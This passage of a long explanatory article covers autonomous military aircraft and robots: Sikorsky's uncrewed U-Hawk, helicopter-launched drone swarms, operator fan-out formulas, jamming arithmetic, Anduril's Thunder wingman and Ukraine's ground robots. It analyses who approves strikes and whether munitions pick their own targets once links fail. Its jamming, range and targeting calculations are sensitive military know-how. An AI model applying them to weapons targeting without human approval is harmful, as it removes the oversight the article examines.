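In the last row, the helicopter burns more than two and a half pounds of fuel for each pound it delivers, even though the 960-nautical-mile round trip is well within its advertised range. The ratio would be worse in a real plan, because the extra tanks add weight and take up cargo space.

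In TechRadar's *'Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away'*, Major General David Gardner, who commands the 101st Airborne Division, says it is difficult to get heavy equipment to troops after the new MV-75 tiltrotors have carried them hundreds of miles. A Humvee can't be slung underneath for 500 miles at tiltrotor speed, he says. The U-Hawk could carry inside some of the cargo that would otherwise hang in a sling, but TWZ notes that the Army is planning air assaults over distances beyond the helicopter's range.

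Losing an aircraft can disrupt the plan more than distance does. In the 60-mile case, with two U-Hawks and half an hour on the ground per round trip, each aircraft makes three trips and both are home after four and a half hours. If an enemy shoots one down on its first approach, the other has to make all six deliveries, which takes nine hours, and the base has to replace the 7,000 pounds of supplies it was carrying. Each load should be a mixture, because losing a flight that carried all the radio batteries could leave the battalion without radios. Longer routes increase the risk because they need more flights. If each flight had a 2% chance of ending in a loss, the chance of losing at least one aircraft would be about 11% over six flights and 25% over fourteen.

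With the usual crew of two pilots and two crew chiefs, six crewed flights would put either 24 people at risk once or the same four people at risk six times. The U-Hawk puts no one at risk in the air, but the danger to troops at the landing zone remains and may grow. Someone has to move 7,000 pounds of cargo off the ramp beside a loud, conspicuous aircraft, and each landing gives the enemy another chance to locate the troops. A robot such as the Hunter WOLF, a six-wheeled vehicle that Sikorsky has shown on the U-Hawk's ramp, could carry some of the cargo away. Commanders may also send the U-Hawk to places where they would not send a crew, exposing the soldiers waiting there to the risks of a landing that would otherwise not have happened.

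It is unclear how many U-Hawks would get past modern air defenses. When TWZ asked what Sikorsky was doing to protect Black Hawks, crewed or not, from these defenses, Benton said he couldn't be specific.

### A helicopter that the infantry can order

A Black Hawk normally belongs to an aviation unit, so a ground commander asks for a flight and aviators decide whether and how to fly it. With the U-Hawk, Sikorsky is offering ground troops more direct control. On its product page, *S-70UAS™ U-Hawk™ Fully Autonomous Helicopter*, Lockheed Martin promises to "put ground forces in control". Bentley told TWZ that the aircraft is designed to directly support the maneuver commander, the officer in charge of the troops fighting on the ground.

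The Army is already trying this with smaller drones. In December 2026 it asked manufacturers for more resupply drones that would be "organic" to tactical commanders, meaning part of their own units, according to Defense Daily's *Army Seeks Industry's Aerial Resupply Drones For Expanded JTAARS Effort*. But the U-Hawk is a full-size helicopter, so it can do much more damage if something goes wrong.

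One difficulty is keeping the U-Hawk apart from the artillery shells, drones and other helicopters in the sky over a battlefield. Cherepinsky says that in civil airspace it will follow the correct routes and procedures. In military airspace it will do what its software calculates is right, which he concedes may not be what the customer wants. To address this, Sikorsky lets a soldier on the spot use the helicopter like a crane to move loads around a field, then hand it to a central drone command with finer control over speed and altitude.

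Airbus has tried part of this with a rival aircraft, the MQ-72C. In Texas in September 2026, a team more than 20 kilometers from the main ground station took control of the helicopter with a portable tablet, gave it several tasks and handed it back, according to Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026). In Alabama, the MQ-72C also rerouted itself around a no-fly zone that appeared during a flight. That is useful if artillery starts firing across its route, but a person still has to draw the zone and send it to the aircraft. A platoon leader would rarely know the artillery's plans, so clearance probably has to come from a headquarters that can see all the traffic, even when someone else is controlling the helicopter.

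It is harder to say who may refuse a flight. A pilot aboard has a personal reason to judge the danger carefully. Bentley told Nieberg, in *This wild new Black Hawk prototype is part drone, part Transformer* (2025), that the U-Hawk can pick emergency landing zones and carry out emergency procedures as a human would, but those abilities only help once something has failed. The ground commander needs the supplies and may not have to answer for the helicopter, while the aviation commander may have to answer for the helicopter but does not need the supplies. A sensible arrangement might let the aviation unit veto a launch and the troops at the landing zone wave off a landing, though the troops would need a working radio link to do so.

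The Army's description of its optionally piloted H-60Mx is more conservative than Sikorsky's sales pitch. *U.S. Army Takes Major Leap into Future of Aviation* (DVIDS, 2026) describes the helicopter as flying either completely on its own or with "a crew supervising remotely from a secure ground station". That crew could include aviators with the authority to refuse a flight.

The U-Hawk will need an aviation unit for maintenance in any case, because an infantry company has no helicopter mechanics. Sikorsky says the aircraft has 95% in common with the rest of the Black Hawk fleet, so the Army's existing mechanics could look after most of it. Infantry could take over loading more easily, though someone would have to teach them the crew chief's part of the job.

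All of this makes it harder to determine who is responsible for a crash. The K-MAX crash involved one small group of operators and the people near the landing zone. With a U-Hawk, one soldier might load the cargo, a second choose the destination, a distant headquarters take over on the way, and a third soldier order the landing, while Sikorsky's software picks the path throughout. Investigators would need a record of who had control at each moment and what that person could see. The Army would also have to decide in advance how far a soldier with an hour's training is responsible for a flight path that the software chose. When the U-Hawk appeared, Army Technology (2025) observed that military culture and doctrine had not yet adapted to full autonomy. Cherepinsky told reporters that how to divide control was "really up to our customer".

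### No first flight yet

The U-Hawk has no announced customer so far. Sikorsky funded the prototype itself. It bought the airframe from the Army in December 2024, according to Fox Business' *See it*, and showed the finished conversion in Washington in October 2025. In November 2025, company officials were aiming for flight tests by mid-2026, production by the end of that year and deliveries in 2027.

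The U-Hawk had not flown by the middle of 2026. On October 8, Jason Wrigley, who handles Black Hawk business development at Sikorsky, said that the aircraft was in a hangar in Connecticut and would fly later in the year, according to The Vanguard USA. About a week later, Benton told reporters that it had entered a flight test program, Defense Daily reported in *Sikorsky’s Unmanned U-Hawk Enters Flight Test Program, Sees ‘More Interest’ From Marines*. Such a program can begin with lengthy ground checks, so his statement doesn't mean that the helicopter had flown. Sikorsky does not appear to have announced a first flight by early December 2026.

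Benton described the Marines as "pretty interested" and said that Sikorsky might also sell the conversion as a kit for existing Black Hawks. Many old airframes are available to convert because the Army has dropped a plan to upgrade about 760 UH-60Ls and is selling them off. But the Army has put its funding for uncrewed Black Hawks into the H-60Mx and Near Earth's RUC-60. Foreign customers would also need an American export license for MATRIX, The Vanguard USA reports.

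Sikorsky has a $15.5 million Marine contract for a much smaller uncrewed helicopter, a version of the Robinson R66 with MATRIX aboard, according to Defense Daily's *Marines Tap Sikorsky, Robinson’s Unmanned R66 For Medium Resupply Drone Development Effort*. Near Earth won a contract in the same program in April 2026 for a drone based on the Bell 505, another light helicopter. Defence Blog's *U.S. Marines to get autonomous cargo helicopter* (2026) reports that Near Earth's drone must carry 1,300 pounds to a landing zone 100 nautical miles away. That is less than a fifth of the U-Hawk's internal load, and moving the battalion's 42,000 pounds of supplies would take 33 flights. But the battalion would lose only about 3% of its supplies if one drone went down, compared with a sixth if a full U-Hawk did.

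### The Marines' other candidates

The MQ-72C is a candidate for a separate Marine program, the Aerial Logistics Connector, which is in its third year of building and testing prototypes. Airbus developed it from the UH-72B Lakota light helicopter. Two lidars and a camera in the nose detect obstacles, and software from the American company Shield AI interprets the images and plans the route. Instructions can travel over the Starlink satellite network, and operators have commanded the aircraft from up to 70 miles away. Airbus staged the Alabama flights for the Army with a safety pilot aboard, and says the pilot never had to take over.

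Airbus's helicopter already flies itself. Airbus also wants clamshell doors in the nose, but does not expect to install them until about 2029 or 2030. The doors change the shape of the nose, so Airbus still has to test them in a wind tunnel and in flight. Sikorsky already has the doors but has not flown them. Its many hours with the optionally piloted Black Hawk are good evidence for MATRIX, but little evidence of how a Black Hawk handles with a new front end and different flight controls.

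Honeywell and Near Earth are converting the other candidate, the Leonardo AW139, which is larger than the Lakota. It made its first autonomous test flight in 2025, as Kress (2025) reported in *Honeywell and Near Earth Autonomy complete first autonomous flight of Leonardo AW139*.

Airbus is also working on the U145, an uncrewed version of the closely related H145. It began flight tests within about six months of its unveiling, according to AIN's *Airbus Starts Flight Campaign With Autonomous H145 Helicopter* (2026). The article describes the aircraft as both autonomous and remotely piloted, so it is unclear whether it could fly its route without a radio link.

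## Drones launched from helicopters

A cargo helicopter has to fly all the way to the landing zone, even a heavily defended one. A helicopter carrying launched effects can stop many miles short and send small drones ahead. Hill (2025), in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Changes the Game for the Army*, argues that the drones also depend on the helicopter, because their range is limited and being carried toward the enemy gives them more time over the area they are watching. Hill is the Lockheed Martin executive who commanded a Black Hawk by tablet from an Army convention.

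Launched effects do several jobs. A scout looks for the enemy with a camera or an infrared sensor. A relay drone passes radio messages between machines that cannot reach each other directly. A jammer disrupts enemy radars or radios with noise, and a decoy gives air defenses something other than the helicopter to track. A strike drone is a loitering munition, which waits over an area and destroys itself when it hits a target.

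The Army groups helicopter-launched drones into short-, medium- and long-range classes, and TWZ reports that drones in any class could scout, jam, act as decoys or strike. Drones that look much alike may therefore do very different jobs. Anduril's Altius-700 can carry sensors, radios or jamming equipment, according to The Aviationist's *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril’s Altius-700* (2026), while the Altius-700M carries a warhead of up to 33 pounds.

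### Out of the tube

A launched effect travels in a tube with its wings folded. Compressed air or a small rocket pushes it out, and the wings spread. Breaking Defense (2021) describes an early launch from a tube on the back of a light truck, in which the drone left with a thump and was out of sight within seconds. Launching from a helicopter is harder because the drone has to clear the air the rotor pushes down. *Apache Helicopter Integrates Launched Effects in Rapid Six-Month Development Effort* (Daniels, 2026) reports that the Army tried it on an Apache attack helicopter on February 26, 2026. The Apache released drones while hovering and while moving, according to Army Recognition.

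The Army itself designed the launcher, the Launched Effects Dispenser for Ground and Rotorcraft (LEDGR). It works with a carrier that holds different mixtures of drones, sensors and munitions. An early version of the carrier, which Defense Daily saw on a Black Hawk, held a pod of four rockets, two air-powered drone tubes and a dummy Hellfire missile. The Army owns the rights to LEDGR's design, so it can share the technology with several manufacturers (Skelley, 2026, *New capability gives Apache ability to control complex unmanned systems*). A companion system called Uncrewed Vehicle Control lets aircrews command different makers' drones without new cockpit equipment for each. Sikorsky also plans to put a launcher for 24 to 50 drones inside the U-Hawk.

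### Getting the picture back

A scout is no use if its report cannot reach anybody. Most of these radios need a fairly clear line between antennas, and helicopters fly low to hide from radar, which puts the curve of the earth in the way. Over smooth ground the greatest distance is roughly

distance in kilometers = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the two antennas in meters. A helicopter at 30 meters and a scout at 100 meters lose each other at about 64 kilometers. If a relay drone climbs to 1,000 meters, the helicopter can reach it from about 153 kilometers away, and the relay can pass messages on to scouts below. Hills shorten all these distances, and so does a weak transmitter.

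In a mesh network, every drone can relay messages for the others. A message hops from drone to drone until it reaches the helicopter, and if the enemy shoots down one drone, the message can take another path. In Hill's imagined operation, the Black Hawk stays at the edge of the contested area and passes the drones' data to troops on the ground and to a division's command center. Kraus Hamdani, a drone maker, told Defense Daily that it was working on relay drones that would find gaps in radio coverage and rearrange themselves to fill them.

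The network also makes it easy to transfer control of a drone. Hill describes a platoon leader taking control of some of the scouts as the platoon advances. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that the Army was testing software for this. In the test, anyone with a suitable handheld device could take over any drone, from a small launched effect to a Gray Eagle weighing nearly two tons. The article presumed that a future AI would settle competing claims to the same drone. But commanders normally settle disputes over priorities, and competing claims can be disputes of this kind, such as whether a scout should watch a platoon's flank or keep looking for a missile launcher.

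### The trial at Fort Irwin

The U.S. Army launched several drones from one helicopter for the first time in June 2026, at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia. The helicopter was an H-60M Black Hawk with a new launcher and radios. It had a crew aboard, and the project is separate from the optionally piloted H-60Mx. The test took 13 months to prepare, according to the Army's *Army conducts successful Launched Effects-Medium Range flight test on Black Hawk* (2026). In July the Army took the system to Project Convergence Capstone 6, an exercise at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* reports that the exercise involved about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies and concepts.

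In the Army's own account, *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* (Ballew, 2026), two scout drones with infrared sensors detected, identified, located and reported a target, and a third drone then struck it. The third drone was a Long-Range Precision Munition, the Army's name for the armed Altius-700M. Anduril's video shows one of its drones hitting what appears to be an armored vehicle. Janes (2026) gives the munition's range as about 290 kilometers, while The Aviationist gives 160. Even the lower figure is more than 14 times the range of a Hellfire missile.

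The helicopter's crew launched and controlled several drones over three days, according to The Aviationist. Medium-range scouts sent target coordinates to the corps, a headquarters above the division. But the munition's product manager told Janes that the Army sees it as a division-level weapon. The aircrew, the division and the corps could all have had a part in the strike, but Ballew does not say which of them approved it.

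The trial is good evidence that a Black Hawk can launch and control several drones in desert heat, and that one drone can hit targets that others have found, but it provides much less evidence about reliability. *Jeden Black Hawk opanuje powietrzną watahę* (Łysoń, 2026) notes that the Army did not disclose how many drones it used, and Ballew gives no count of missed targets or false reports. The munition was new and had been test-launched only nine times by the end of an exercise in Morocco that spring. The Army nevertheless plans to field it in fiscal year 2027.

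### How many drones one person can supervise

Jason Wrigley of Sikorsky told The Aviationist that the company expects Black Hawks to work with many drones at once. Whether a crew can keep up depends on how often each drone needs help and how long the help takes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, gave researchers a way to estimate this. Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The number of machines that one person can handle, called fan-out, is then

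number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a scout can fly by itself for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. The formula gives 90/15 + 1 = 7 scouts. While the operator helps one scout, the other six fly unattended. Helping those six takes 90 seconds, so the operator gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

This only works if the drones take turns. Seven scouts flying in line abreast may all reach the same jammer at the same moment, and then all seven need help. At 15 seconds each, the last one waits 90 seconds, during which a drone flying at 100 knots covers two and a half nautical miles. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula:

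number of machines = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of 15 seconds cuts the number of scouts one operator can handle from seven to four. A simpler check also gives four. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. An operator is busy all the time with seven scouts and 71% of the time with five, so four is the most that keeps the operator under the 70% limit.

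To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. Queues caused some of the delay, but operators failing to notice that a drone needed help caused 63% of the waiting time when the plan changed rarely and 72% when it changed often. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

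More computer help was not always better. One group got computer advice on avoiding busy periods, and its members became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, but even there the predicted number fell by 36%. The percentages are rough because each version had only three users. The 36% drop is still worrying, because those users had the least to do and yet overlooked drones that needed help, and operators can't veto an action they haven't noticed.

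*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) also found that the two most common models overestimated how many robots people handled. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who trusts the 90-second scout for only 45 seconds will check it twice as often and can handle four scouts instead of seven.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* offers a counterargument, finding that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the fan-out figure. In its simulations, robots surveyed an area while software chose which robot the operator should help next. Good scheduling would help a helicopter crew too, but a strike drone that has to wait may run out of fuel or lose its target, whereas a survey robot can usually finish the job later.

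### OFFSET's swarm commanders

DARPA tested much larger groups in its OFFSET program, which ended with an exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. In one of the program's two teams, a single commander wearing a virtual reality headset supervised small drones and wheeled robots as they searched a mock town. On the main days of measurement, the commander had roughly 80 to 90 real vehicles. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They estimated the commanders' workload from heart rate, breathing, voice and other signals, and 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates reached the overload level. The other team's final exercise was meant to test one operator with more than 150 vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

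These numbers are far above seven because the commander gave orders to groups. Adams compared the job to that of a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University. A typical order was to survey a building. Software then picked the drones, planned their paths and replaced any whose batteries ran low. If each 15-second order covers a group of 12 drones, the formula that gave seven drones gives seven groups, or 84 drones.

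The two commanders were also unusually well prepared, having helped build the system and worked on the project for four years. Other team members changed batteries and watched for accidents. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used a model's average for the visual part of the workload, which is a large gap because the job is mostly looking. The "enemies" in the town were printed square codes that a drone could read with its camera and look up in a table, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred figure was a fighter or a civilian. That decision could take much longer than 15 seconds and can't be made for 12 figures at once.

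The size of a swarm also changes during a mission, as drones arrive, break down or get shot down. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 moving drones, one of which vanished partway through. The viewers had to name its color and rate their own workload. Accuracy changed little when a clip had two more drones than the one before, but it fell when there were eight or more extra. After a small drop in numbers, people often still reported a workload closer to that of the larger group. The test was online and involved only watching, without flying or weapons, but it suggests that a crew should release its drones a few at a time, and should not be expected to make careful decisions just after taking over another crew's whole group in mid-battle.

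### Where a person approves the target

The Army has not published a step-by-step account of who did what in the July strike. A mission of the same kind, with two scouts and one strike drone, would go roughly like this:

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | An infrared sensor picks up a hot shape among rocks | Scout drone |
| Identify and locate | Software labels the shape a missile launcher and works out its coordinates | Scout drones |
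| Report | The label, coordinates and perhaps a picture travel over the mesh | Drones and helicopter |
| **Approve** | **Somebody checks the report against the positions of friendly troops and civilians, and orders an attack on that vehicle** | **Commander or aircrew** |
| Fly out | The strike drone goes to the coordinates | Strike drone |
| Find again | The strike drone's own camera looks for the vehicle | Strike drone, with a person if the link holds |
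| Hit | The drone keeps the vehicle in view and dives | Strike drone |
| Check | A scout looks at the damage | Scout drone and a person |

The person in the fourth row may see only what the scouts sent, so an error in the first two rows would directly affect the decision.

Approval for a strike can also become outdated during the flight. For example, a strike drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour needs 33 minutes to cover 100 kilometers. By then, a truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour could be 22 kilometers away, and a different truck could be in its place. The scouts can help by continuing to watch and sending corrections. A second approval just before the dive would be better, because a person could compare the strike drone's picture with the original report and call off the attack. However, this requires a working radio link at the end of the flight, when it is most likely to fail.

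### Jamming and the last few kilometers

A jammer works by being louder than the operator at the drone's antenna. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so if the two transmitters are equally strong and nothing blocks either signal,

jammer's advantage = (distance to operator / distance to jammer)²

Suppose the operator stays 20 kilometers behind the drone and the jammer is next to the target. When the drone is 10 kilometers from the target, the jammer's signal is four times as strong as the operator's. At one kilometer, it is 400 times as strong. Directional antennas and radios that hop between frequencies can overcome much of this interference, but the drone is still flying toward the jammer. The drone also descends as it attacks, so a hill may block its link to the nearest relay.

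In Ukraine both armies jam drones constantly, and pilots of small attack drones often lose their video late in the dive. Makers there have tried two main remedies. Some drones trail a fiber-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. The cable can snag or break, and it would be little use to a drone that has to fly 100 kilometers from a helicopter. Other drones carry a small computer that, once the pilot has marked a vehicle on the screen, steers the drone into it without a link to the pilot.

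In that second arrangement, the pilot chooses the target and the software only keeps the lock. Keeping a lock is fairly simple. The software stores a patch of the image, finds the closest match in the next frame, and steers to keep it centered. It doesn't have to distinguish a tank from a tractor. To choose a target, software has to search a whole scene, classify the objects in it, and pick one to attack. It can make a mistake at each stage, and nobody can correct it when the link is down.

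Finding a target again falls between the two. If the vehicle drives behind trees and two similar vehicles come out, the software has to decide which one the pilot meant. A strike drone that has flown a long way to old coordinates has to make the same kind of judgment when it arrives, even if nothing has interrupted it. A commander can reduce the risk of a mistake in advance by limiting the search to a small area and a few minutes, and by having the drone give up if it finds no good match or more than one. These limits also affect how US rules classify the weapon.

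Jamming gives armies a strong reason to put target recognition on the drone, but it doesn't by itself require the drone to choose its own targets. A person can pick a target while the link still works, and the drone can stay locked onto it through jamming. The case for letting the drone choose is strongest when a target, such as a radar that switches on for 30 seconds, appears only after the link has failed.

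The Army's account of Project Convergence is unclear about whether one munition chose its own target. Ballew writes that in a separate demonstration, a crewed aircraft launched the Long-Range Precision Munition, which "independently identified and terminated a high-priority threat". The munition may have recognized a vehicle that people had already described and located for it, or it may have searched an area and picked the vehicle itself. A commander would need to know which before sending it near civilians.

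### Anduril's uncrewed wingman

Anduril wants crewed helicopters to fly with a drone much bigger than launched effects, which are small and mostly expendable. On July 20, 2026, at the Farnborough air show in England, it announced Thunder, an armed, uncrewed tiltrotor it is developing with the air taxi company Archer. Thunder would take off like a helicopter, tilt its rotors to fly faster, and keep up with an Apache. Anduril plans a first flight in 2027 and production around 2029 or 2030, although its software has been flying on other aircraft for two years, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril reveals Thunder, a ‘loyal wingman’ drone for helicopters* (2026).

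One Thunder could carry 10 Hellfire missiles, 16 launched effects or 76 rockets, plus a dozen munitions for shooting down drones. Defense One's *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters* reports the company's claim that pairing three Thunders with each Apache would triple the available munitions. That is about right for Hellfires, since an Apache can carry 16 and three Thunders would bring the total to 46. Anduril has not given a price, but its president, Chris Brose, says an army could afford to lose a Thunder if it had to.

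Brose attributes much of the design to lessons from Ukraine. Anduril's press release, which Military Times (2026) quotes, also cites the danger cheap weapons pose to helicopter crews. Thunder would take the more exposed positions, but the crew would still have to be near enough to command it, perhaps through relays. The enemy would have good reason to jam that link.

Britain may be an early customer. The British Army wants an uncrewed wingman for its Apaches by 2030 and has divided £10 million among four companies, including Anduril, to develop one (Jennings, *UK downselects to four companies for Apache loyal wingman effort*, 2026). Thunder appears to fit the project, according to Axios' *Anduril uncloaks Thunder, an attack aircraft built alongside Archer* (2026). Defense Daily's *Anduril, GKN Team On British Army Autonomous UAS Project* describes the British aircraft as "commanded but not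 controlled" by the Apache, meaning the crew would give it missions and leave the flying to software.

Anduril expects Thunders to fly in groups of three to six alongside a crewed helicopter. If three of them carried only launched effects, an Apache's crew of two would be responsible for 48 small drones and the three tiltrotors. With six Thunders, the total would be more than 100 aircraft. OFFSET's commander handled similar numbers, but from a building that was not under fire, and without having to fly a helicopter. The plan is realistic only if the crew gives very few orders and each order covers many machines.

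Anduril's software, Lattice, is supposed to make that possible. According to company text in HeliOps, it turns an operator's intent into decisions about route, timing, tasking and keeping aircraft apart. Most of these concern movement, but "tasking" could mean sending one Thunder to look behind a hill or deciding which Thunder fires at which vehicle. The company says crews will be free to concentrate on the most important decisions, but its executives declined to tell Breaking Defense much about how crews would command the aircraft.

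## Robotic ground vehicles in trials and in Ukraine

Ground robots can carry water and ammunition from a helicopter's ramp to the troops. When Sikorsky unveiled the U-Hawk in October 2025, it showed a robot for this job, the six-wheeled Hunter WOLF from the American company HDT, driving out of the helicopter's nose.

The WOLF weighs 3,600 pounds empty. The data sheet current at the time of the show, HDT Global's *HDT Hunter WOLF* (2025), lists a payload of 2,200 pounds, and the January 2026 revision, HDT Robotics' *HDT Hunter WOLF*, lists 2,800. A diesel engine recharges the battery on the move. With a full load, the robot can cover about 200 miles off-road, or 8 miles silently on the battery alone, at up to 10 mph. It can supply 15 kilowatts of electricity to other equipment. A soldier can steer it with a one-handed controller, which had a range of 600 meters in the 2025 version, and HDT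 offers a kit that lets the robot follow waypoints and avoid obstacles.

A fully loaded WOLF weighs 6,400 pounds, which is within the 7,000 that Sikorsky says the U-Hawk can carry inside. But the robot itself accounts for more than half of that limit, so a flight that brings one can deliver at most 3,400 pounds of supplies. It would make more sense to deliver the robot once and leave it with the troops. The robot would then need three loads to move 7,000 pounds of cargo from a later flight. If the troops are a mile from the landing site, it would have to drive five miles, which takes half an hour at top speed, plus the time to load and unload. Meanwhile, much of the cargo would sit in the open where a helicopter had just landed.

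The demonstration, held at an exhibition with a helicopter that had not yet flown, showed that the robot fits through the nose and can get down the ramp. It left open how well the ramp works on a slope or soft ground, and who unstraps the robot when nobody is aboard. Benton called the U-Hawk the "first and only air assault helicopter delivering tactical vehicles to the front line", Army Technology reports. That claim was premature, and HDT's own data sheets list three WOLFs as fitting inside a Chinook. But a standard Black Hawk can carry one only in a sling, so the U-Hawk's doors would be a real gain for a helicopter of its size. HDT has since sent WOLFs out for military training and evaluation, according to *Hunter WOLF Unmanned Ground Vehicle Deployed for Military Training and Evaluation*, but there are no published results.

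### Ditches, grass and mud

Flight software mostly has to find empty space and stay in it. It has to judge the ground only when it lands, while a ground robot has to judge it at every meter. The robot's sensors also sit low, so they see the ground at a shallow angle, and a hole is much harder to see than a wall. If a sensor is looking across a ditch, the part of the far side that it can see is

visible depth = ditch width × sensor height / distance to the ditch

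A ground robot with a sensor one meter up can see only the top five centimeters of the far side of a one-meter-wide ditch from 20 meters away. That is too little to show whether the ditch is a shallow rut or deep enough for the robot to fall into. From five meters away, the robot can see only the top 20 centimeters, and at 10 mph it is about a second from the edge. A helicopter or scouting drone can look straight down into the ditch.

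Plants cause the opposite problem. A lidar pulse bounces off tall grass much as it does off a rock, and a helicopter can safely avoid both. A ground robot that avoided all grass could not cross a field, so its software has to predict which obstacles will bend. The software also has to predict which surfaces will hold the robot's weight, because cameras and lidar don't measure the strength of what lies underneath. A plank over a trench may carry a person but break under a loaded robot, and a crust of dry soil can hide deep mud.

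Ukrainian planners deal with this by studying the ground before the robots set off. A staff officer of the Khartiia Brigade, a National Guard unit, says in United24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault* that pits, craters and trenches endanger ground robots. His team plots exact routes on detailed aerial maps and updates them almost daily, because a single rainstorm can change the ground dramatically.

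Radio also works less well near the ground. An antenna one meter up on a robot and another two meters up beside its operator lose contact at about 10 kilometers, even over perfectly smooth ground, according to the formula for drone radios given earlier. Hills, buildings and wet leaves shorten this range a great deal. A relay drone hovering at 100 meters could stay in the robot's line of sight for about 45 kilometers over smooth ground.

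A ground robot has one advantage over a helicopter in that it can brake and wait for help without crashing if its software can't determine what to do. Stopping is a good safety rule on a training range, but at the front a robot standing in an open field is an easy target.

### Driving, following and navigating alone

In remote driving, a person watches the robot's video, judges the terrain and steers. People are good at recognizing mud and guessing whether a bush will give way, but driving this way requires a continuous link and hours of concentration. Army Technology reports that operators in Ukraine also drive the THeMIS, a robot from the Estonian company Milrem, mostly by remote control.

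Following a leader is easier for software because the leader has already chosen the path. Army Guide lists a "Follow-Me" kit for an older, lighter WOLF that works without GPS. The leader's footsteps are decent evidence that the route is passable, although a three-ton robot may sink where a person did not. The method suits a marching platoon that wants its packs carried, but it does not help much with a supply run under enemy drones because it puts a person at the front of the convoy.

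When a robot navigates alone, its software has to assess ditches, grass and mud. The best combat evidence comes from the Lava regiment, part of the National Guard's Khartiia corps. In autumn 2026 one of its robots drove 93% of a 20-kilometer supply route by itself, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *"Лава" вперше в історії провела успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту*. Another robot had already driven the route and scanned it with lidar to build a three-dimensional model. The supply robot followed this model and used its cameras to detect the road, the verge and any obstacles. An operator could adjust its track or speed and drove the remaining 1.4 kilometers.

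Some coverage left out the operator's part. UNIAN's *Перша у світі бойова місія без людини* ("The world's first combat mission without a human") says that the robot covered nearly 20 kilometers without intervention. The corps did not explain why the operator took over for the 1.4 kilometers, which may well have been the hardest part. The software also did not have to find a way across unknown ground, because the route had already been scanned. A first robot still has to cross that ground, and shelling can change the route soon afterward.

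Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground robot battalion, said the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher". He wants one dispatcher to handle several robots. The fan-out formula, applied to this trip at a constant speed, gives 18.6/1.4 + 1, or about 14 robots per dispatcher. As with the drones, this estimate is far too high if several robots need help at once, and near the front someone also has to watch for mines and attack drones.

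### 31,398 missions in a month

Ukraine's robots completed 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The defense ministry's monthly figures in Slovo i Dilo's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) total about 171,000 missions for the first ten months of the year. *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) reports that the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 by early June.

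The ministry verifies each mission through Delta, the military's digital map of the battlefield. Units earn points for each success and can spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to log every successful trip. If a drone destroys a robot halfway, the total probably doesn't include that mission. The figures are strong evidence of heavy use, but they don't give a success rate.

It is harder to say how many robots Ukraine has. The ministry contracted more than 22,000 in roughly the first half of 2026, nearly twice the number for all of 2025, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026) puts the half-year figure at 25,000 and reports President Volodymyr Zelensky's target of 50,000 for the year. These figures are for orders and plans, and the only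 published count of deliveries, 1,028 robots by early June, covers a single online marketplace.

Most of these robots are much smaller than the WOLF, and the ministry says they typically carry 200 to 300 kilograms. According to Dnes.bg's *Бойни роботи на повече от 10 км зад руските линии*, the Third Army Corps reported more than 15,700 robot missions and about 3,300 tonnes of cargo during an offensive near Lyman. That averages 210 kilograms a trip, which fits the ministry's range and is about a sixth of what a WOLF can carry. At that rate, the battalion's 42,000 pounds of supplies in the U-Hawk example would take 91 trips. But losing one robot would mean losing only about 1% of those supplies, and UNIAN, citing AP, gives robot prices from about $1,000 to $64,000.

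Ukraine does not appear to publish its own losses of ground robots. A soldier of the 3rd Assault Brigade with the call sign El Greco estimated that first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones that a pilot steers by live video, eventually destroy 75% to 80% of ground robots. Dnes.bg's *Украински робот взриви сграда, контролирана от руснаците* relays his estimate from a Forbes report. The risk on a single trip may be much lower. A robot with a 5% chance of being hit on each trip, for example, would last 20 trips on average. A platoon commander quoted by UNIAN said that in some weeks the enemy destroys three or four robots.

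Russian losses are also uncertain. Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine has claimed more than 4,000 hits in 2026 alone, but that its General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. The two counts must measure different things, perhaps hits and confirmed losses. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) gives more than 500 for August, so Russia must be using many ground robots too.

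### What the robots do all day

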